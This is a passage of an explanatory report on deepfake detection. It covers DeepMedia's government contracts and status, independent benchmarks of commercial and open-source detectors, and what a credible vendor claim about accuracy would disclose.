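There is also no documented case of an agency cancelling, suspending or reviewing a DeepMedia contract because of the article. The article had no visible effect on the company's standing with the government, though an agency could have decided against a new award without leaving a public record.

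### The Hive contract

In December 2024 the Defense Department gave a deepfake detection contract to Hive, a rival of DeepMedia. The two-year contract was worth $2.4 million, and the department chose Hive from 36 firms, according to Biometric Update. Hive was to work with the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and supply intelligence agencies with models they could run offline on their own premises, according to the company's announcement in Defense and Munitions.

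Nothing indicates that Hive's contract was a judgment on DeepMedia. DeepMedia may not have been among the 36 firms, and the Army gave it its own contract a month later. The two contracts are also similar in size, at about $1.2 million a year for Hive and $1 million a year for DeepMedia.

Hive's success doesn't settle the technical argument either. Its chief executive, Kevin Guo, said that every image from one of these generators contains a pattern "if you know where to look for it". Farid's objection was about cases where the detector hasn't learned what to look for. Both can be right, because a new generator's output may contain a pattern that no detector can recognise yet.

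### DeepMedia's status in 2026

Public records on DeepMedia become sparse during 2025. In August, HigherGov still listed the January contract as the company's most recent federal award. DeepMedia's federal registration, renewed in October 2024, was due to expire on 24 October 2025. In September, its website still named the Defense Department as a current customer, which was accurate if the Army contract was still running.

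That contract should have ended in July 2026, but it is unknown whether DeepMedia completed the work or won any more. Gartner's directory of business software still listed DeepMedia and DeepID that month, with pricing based on the number of files checked. But the product description dated from October 2025, and the listing's two reviews had the same text. Both praised the software for face verification, which is a different task from detecting deepfakes.

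## How accurate are commercial detectors when outsiders test them?

Outside tests of commercial detectors have found accuracy rates from 41 to 99.9 percent, depending on the product, the media tested, and how the testers chose that media. None of these tests included DeepMedia's detector, so they can't confirm or refute the company's own figures.

### Why scores fall outside the laboratory

Part of the drop comes from unfamiliar generators. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) measured this on suspicious media from social networks and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. Two open-source video detectors were about 21 percent less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, such as OpenAI's Sora, than on other videos. After the researchers retrained the detectors on part of the new collection, the gap shrank to about 5 percent.

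Other weaknesses were harder to fix. Most video detectors look for manipulation in faces. When a forger had changed an object, a place or a body instead, detectors were less accurate than on other videos. Before retraining, their accuracy was 17 percent lower, and afterwards it was 35 percent lower, perhaps because retraining had mainly improved detection of fake faces. Detectors also had trouble with videos that mixed real and fake faces. In audio, background music was associated with a 26 percent rise in the share of fakes that retrained detectors missed, and forgers can easily add music.

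Small edits are difficult for a different reason: most of the picture is authentic, which pulls a score for the whole image towards "real". *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) describes AI edits made on a phone to a real photo as the hardest kind of image in its test.

Social networks also shrink and recompress files, which can destroy the fine detail that detectors use. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark by the company Sumsub in which simple quality changes defeated most open-source detectors. But Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, found that extra compression, blur or rotation made little difference to most detectors on political deepfakes from social media. The platforms had already compressed those files, so the fine detail was probably already lost.

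### The CSIRO study and DeepMedia's reply

On 13 March 2025, Australia's national science agency, CSIRO (2025), announced the results of a study with South Korea's Sungkyunkwan University. The researchers found that none of the 16 leading detectors they assessed could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. They listed 18 factors that affect accuracy, including how developers process data and how they train and test the model. One detector, trained on celebrities' faces, was much worse at detecting fakes of people who weren't famous.

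Ofman (2025) replied for DeepMedia five days later in *Reevaluating Deepfake Detection Research*. He objected that the 16 detectors were open-source. He argued that commercial detectors were much more accurate because companies can pay for larger and fresher training data and can combine several models. To support combining models, he cited Kristen Moore of CSIRO, who recommends using multiple detectors. Moore co-wrote the study he was criticising, which he seems to have mistaken for two separate studies.

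Ofman was right about the scope, because a test of open-source tools can't show that a commercial one fails. But he gave no accuracy figure for DeepMedia's detector and cited no outside test of it. He agreed that commercial detectors needed harder and more realistic tests.

### Do commercial detectors do better on real deepfakes?

Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a good check on Ofman's argument because Chandra and colleagues ran both open-source and commercial detectors on it. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, all from 2024, in 52 languages.

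The AUC of the open-source detectors was on average 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images than on the datasets in their original publications. One audio detector fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The paper gives the fall for video as 50 percent, but the AUCs in its table work out to a fall of about 41 percent.

The researchers also tested 22 commercial models from seven vendors: Hive, Reality Defender, Pindrop, AI or Not, Hiya, Fraunhofer and Sensity AI. They used the versions available in December 2024. Their contracts required them to keep each vendor's results anonymous, so they published only the best result for each kind of media.

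| Media | Best commercial accuracy | AUC | Fakes missed | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 78% | 0.79 | 23% | 77% |
| Audio | 89% | 0.93 | 16% | 89% |
| Images | 82% | 0.90 | 29% | 99% |

Ofman was right that commercial detectors do better than open-source ones, and probably right that data is a large part of the reason. When Chandra and colleagues retrained the open-source models on 60 percent of the collection and tested them on the rest, the best reached 75 percent accuracy for video and 86 percent for audio, within three points of the best commercial products. But the best commercial video model still got 22 of every 100 videos wrong.

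The image result also shows how a percentage can mislead. When this detector called an image fake, it was right 99 percent of the time. A vendor could truthfully advertise "99 percent" on that basis, even though the detector missed 29 percent of the fakes.

The test was harder than ordinary use in that people often submitted media because they couldn't tell whether it was real. It was easier in that the researchers dropped items they couldn't label and excluded files from a detector's score if that detector couldn't process them. They also labelled some audio as fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed, which probably inflates the commercial audio score.

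Chandra and colleagues concluded that no commercial model matched human forensic analysts, whose accuracy they put at 90 percent or more. They inferred that figure from a double-checked sample in which their own labellers disagreed less than 10 percent of the time. It is a reasonable guess, but nobody tested the analysts on items known to be real or fake.

### Combining detectors, and comparing them with people

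Ofman also argued that combining models makes commercial detectors stronger. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) tested this with 95 detectors they trained from published designs. None was a commercial product, so the result is evidence about combining models, not about any vendor's detector.

The idea for the study came from a US judge who asked the researchers to make a deepfake of him chopping wood. AI detectors failed to spot the fakes, perhaps because the camera moved, the face was small and the axe sometimes hid it. The researchers then had volunteers film themselves at home on their own devices, doing things like drinking coffee or opening a closet. They made 500 face-swapped fakes alongside 500 real videos, and compared the detectors' results on these videos with their results on DF40, a standard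 benchmark with clearer, mostly frontal faces.

| Who judged the videos | Accuracy on DF40 | Accuracy on home videos |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, on average | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| All the detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| One person, on average | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Several people combined | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

Ofman's method of combining detectors added 26 points on the standard benchmark but only 7 on the home videos, which were unfamiliar footage. Random guessing would score 50 on those videos. A company with better training data might gain more from the method.

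The people came from an online panel and weren't forensic experts, and about six of them saw each video. They mostly erred by accepting fakes, while the detectors mostly erred by flagging real videos. On the home videos, adding the detectors didn't make the group more accurate, but it eliminated the few cases where the group had been confidently wrong. A newsroom with a doubtful phone video might learn more from asking six colleagues than from running one of these detectors. But some of the fakes came from free face-swapping tools that amateurs can use, and people might do worse on more polished ones.

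### Tests that name the products

Journalists ran some of the earlier outside tests, including NPR's test of voice detectors in April 2024. Several benchmarks have since published scores for named products on newer fakes. Lin and colleagues at Purdue University used political images and videos that had circulated on social media. Deshmukh and colleagues chose 100 images for their difficulty. The speech results come from a leaderboard run by Podonos, as reported in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* by Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), who all work for Neural Defend, the vendor in first place.

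Reality Defender and Hive appear in all three benchmarks, so their scores show how much the test matters.

| Benchmark and test date | Media | Reality Defender | Hive | Best commercial tool | Calling everything fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, September 2025 | 232 political images | 93.5% | 83.6% | 93.5% (Reality Defender) | 86.2% |
| Lin and colleagues, September 2025 | 173 political videos | not tested | 44.5% | 77.3% (Incode) | 81.5% |
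| Deshmukh and colleagues, July 2026 | 100 hard images | 85% | 45% | 96% (Neural Defend) | 79% |
| Selvarajan and colleagues, October 2026 | 4,524 clips of English speech | 71.3% | 83.5% | 99.9% (Neural Defend) | 50% |

The last column matters because most of the images and videos in the first three rows were fake. In the Purdue test, only four of the nine commercial image tools beat a program that calls everything fake, and none of the three video tools did. AI or Not scored 75 percent on video, but its published rates imply that it flagged about 19 of the 32 real videos as fake. Lin and colleagues note that several companies claim more than 98 or 99 percent accuracy, while four of the tools they tested scored below 65 percent. They don't say whether the same companies made those four tools.

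General-purpose AI models were competitive with dedicated detectors. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an AUC of 0.85 on the political videos, higher than any of the dedicated commercial tools. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid models of this kind benefit from looking up information online. If so, GPT-5 may have checked whether the events in a video happened, as well as analyzing the images.

Incode's use of the Purdue results shows why buyers should read the original paper. Incode's chief executive, Ricardo Amper, wrote in The Hacker News (2025) that the company's detector had 91 percent accuracy on images and the highest accuracy of any commercial detector on video. Both statements are true, but he left out the AUCs, which were 0.53 for images and 0.45 for video, about what guessing would give. He also didn't mention that the tool had rejected some of the files, or that calling every video fake would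 have scored higher.

Hive's 45 percent on the hard images came instead from the cut-off, which the researchers set at the same level for every tool. Its AUC was a good 0.90, but at that cut-off it never flagged a real photo and missed about 70 percent of the fakes. TruthScan had the same problem. A customer who knew this could lower the cut-off, but would need labelled images to find the right level. Neural Defend scored 96 percent, though it wrongly flagged 3 of the 21 real photos. With so few real photos, its usual false positive rate could be much lower or higher.

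### Can a detector really reach 99 percent?

Commercial detectors can be very accurate on clean speech. On the Podonos leaderboard of 29 October 2026, five of the 18 commercial entries scored above 99 percent. The test used 4,524 clips, half of them real and half from about 25 voice generators, and Neural Defend's two models made three mistakes each. Podonos keeps the correct labels private, so vendors couldn't simply train on the answers.

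Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* listed only two systems with scores above 95 percent in May 2026 and 13 by October. Much of the increase came from new entrants, as the leaderboard grew from 8 systems to 28. One of the two leaders in May was a Resemble AI detector, which scored 98.05 percent in a test that Podonos ran itself. Resemble's Zohaib Ahmed had claimed 98 percent before the Senate two years earlier. The result doesn't prove his claim, because the model may well have changed, but it shows that a vendor's high figure can hold up in an outside test.

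The leaderboard also supports Ofman's distinction between commercial and open-source tools. Nine of the 11 systems with downloadable weights scored between 48 and 63 percent on a test where guessing would score 50 percent.

There are limits to what these scores mean for a bank or a newsroom:

- The clips are short, clear and in English, with an average length of 4.8 seconds. Podonos has made versions that imitate phone lines but has published no results for them.
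- The real voices come from three public collections, which developers could have used for training.
- Most vendors now run their own detector and send in its answers, so Podonos can't be sure that customers get the same model.
- Since October, each vendor has seen its score before deciding whether to publish it. Poor results may therefore stay hidden.

Even so, this is better evidence than a vendor's test on its own data. DeepMedia could enter the leaderboard too, and a good score there would be more convincing than the 97 percent accuracy it claims for voices.

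### Newer test sets

Public test sets age quickly and can leak into training data. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection by Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human rights group WITNESS that is meant to stay current. It has more than 50,000 items and is designed for breadth, with 250 images from each of 43 generators and audio from 40 voice generation methods. It also includes real cases from journalists and human rights defenders. The team plans to add new generators as they appear.

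The paper gives no detector scores. It also advises buyers not to use the collection to judge commercial products, because its makers can't stop vendors from training on it. A private test set would be better for that purpose.

NIST, the US standards institute, is also running a new evaluation called Deepfakes 2026. Its *GenAI* page describes a test built from pictures of people who don't exist. The organisers swap faces, bodies and backgrounds, and make subtle changes meant to fool detectors. The page has no results yet. It cites a 45 to 50 percent drop in performance between academic tests and real use, but this matches the Deepfake-Eval-2024 range for open-source models and shouldn't be read as a figure for commercial ones.

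### Farid's view in 2026

Hany Farid, now a professor at Dartmouth (Resmer, *Digital Forensics Expert Hany Farid Vets Deepfakes at Vermont Tech Jam*, 2026), was one of the experts who questioned the industry's claims in 2024. He sounds less confident today, even about his own work. In June, PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) reported that AI fakes had made him doubt his skill. In July, he said deepfakes were evading tools he had created to spot them, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

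Farid's remarks are compatible with the 99 percent scores for speech, because a benchmark measures average performance on a fixed set of clips, while a forensic expert is more likely to be asked about difficult cases. His remarks are also a judgment rather than a measurement, so a buyer can't use them to estimate how often a particular product fails.

He estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. That would make false alarms less of a problem, but "fake" may include more than AI-made media, and popular content isn't typical of everything a platform has to check.

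### What a credible accuracy claim would disclose

WITNESS has proposed criteria for judging detectors, called TRIED (Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection). Roca and colleagues summarise its priorities as real-world applicability, contextual relevance, accessibility and fairness. These are broader than accuracy, but each suggests something a vendor should disclose alongside its accuracy percentage.

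For real-world applicability, a vendor should report results on media that circulated online, and say when and where the testers found them. Contextual relevance means covering the customer's own languages and kinds of media. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, for example, retrained audio detectors were 7 percent less accurate on languages other than English. Accessibility includes whether a person without forensic training can rely on the default settings. Hive's default settings were unreliable on the hard images. The vendor should also explain what the tool reports when it can't classify a file. WITNESS's own collection of real cases has a third label for cases that experts couldn't resolve. For fairness, the vendor should give error rates for different groups of people.

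The benchmarks suggest that a vendor should also publish both error rates at the cut-off customers will use, the number of real and fake items, and the results for each generator, including the worst. It should name the version tested, say who chose the files and who ran the test, and report how many files the detector declined to score. Reality Defender declined 17 percent of the Podonos clips, including every clip shorter than 1.5 seconds, and its score covers only the rest.

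A claim with most of this information would fit in a short paragraph, as in this invented example: "In June 2026 a university tested version 4 on 1,000 real and 1,000 fake videos that it had collected from social media that spring. At the default setting, the detector flagged 3 percent of the real videos, missed 14 percent of the fakes and declined to judge 5 percent of all files. It did worst on edits that didn't involve a face, missing 40 percent of them. We did not see the videos beforehand."
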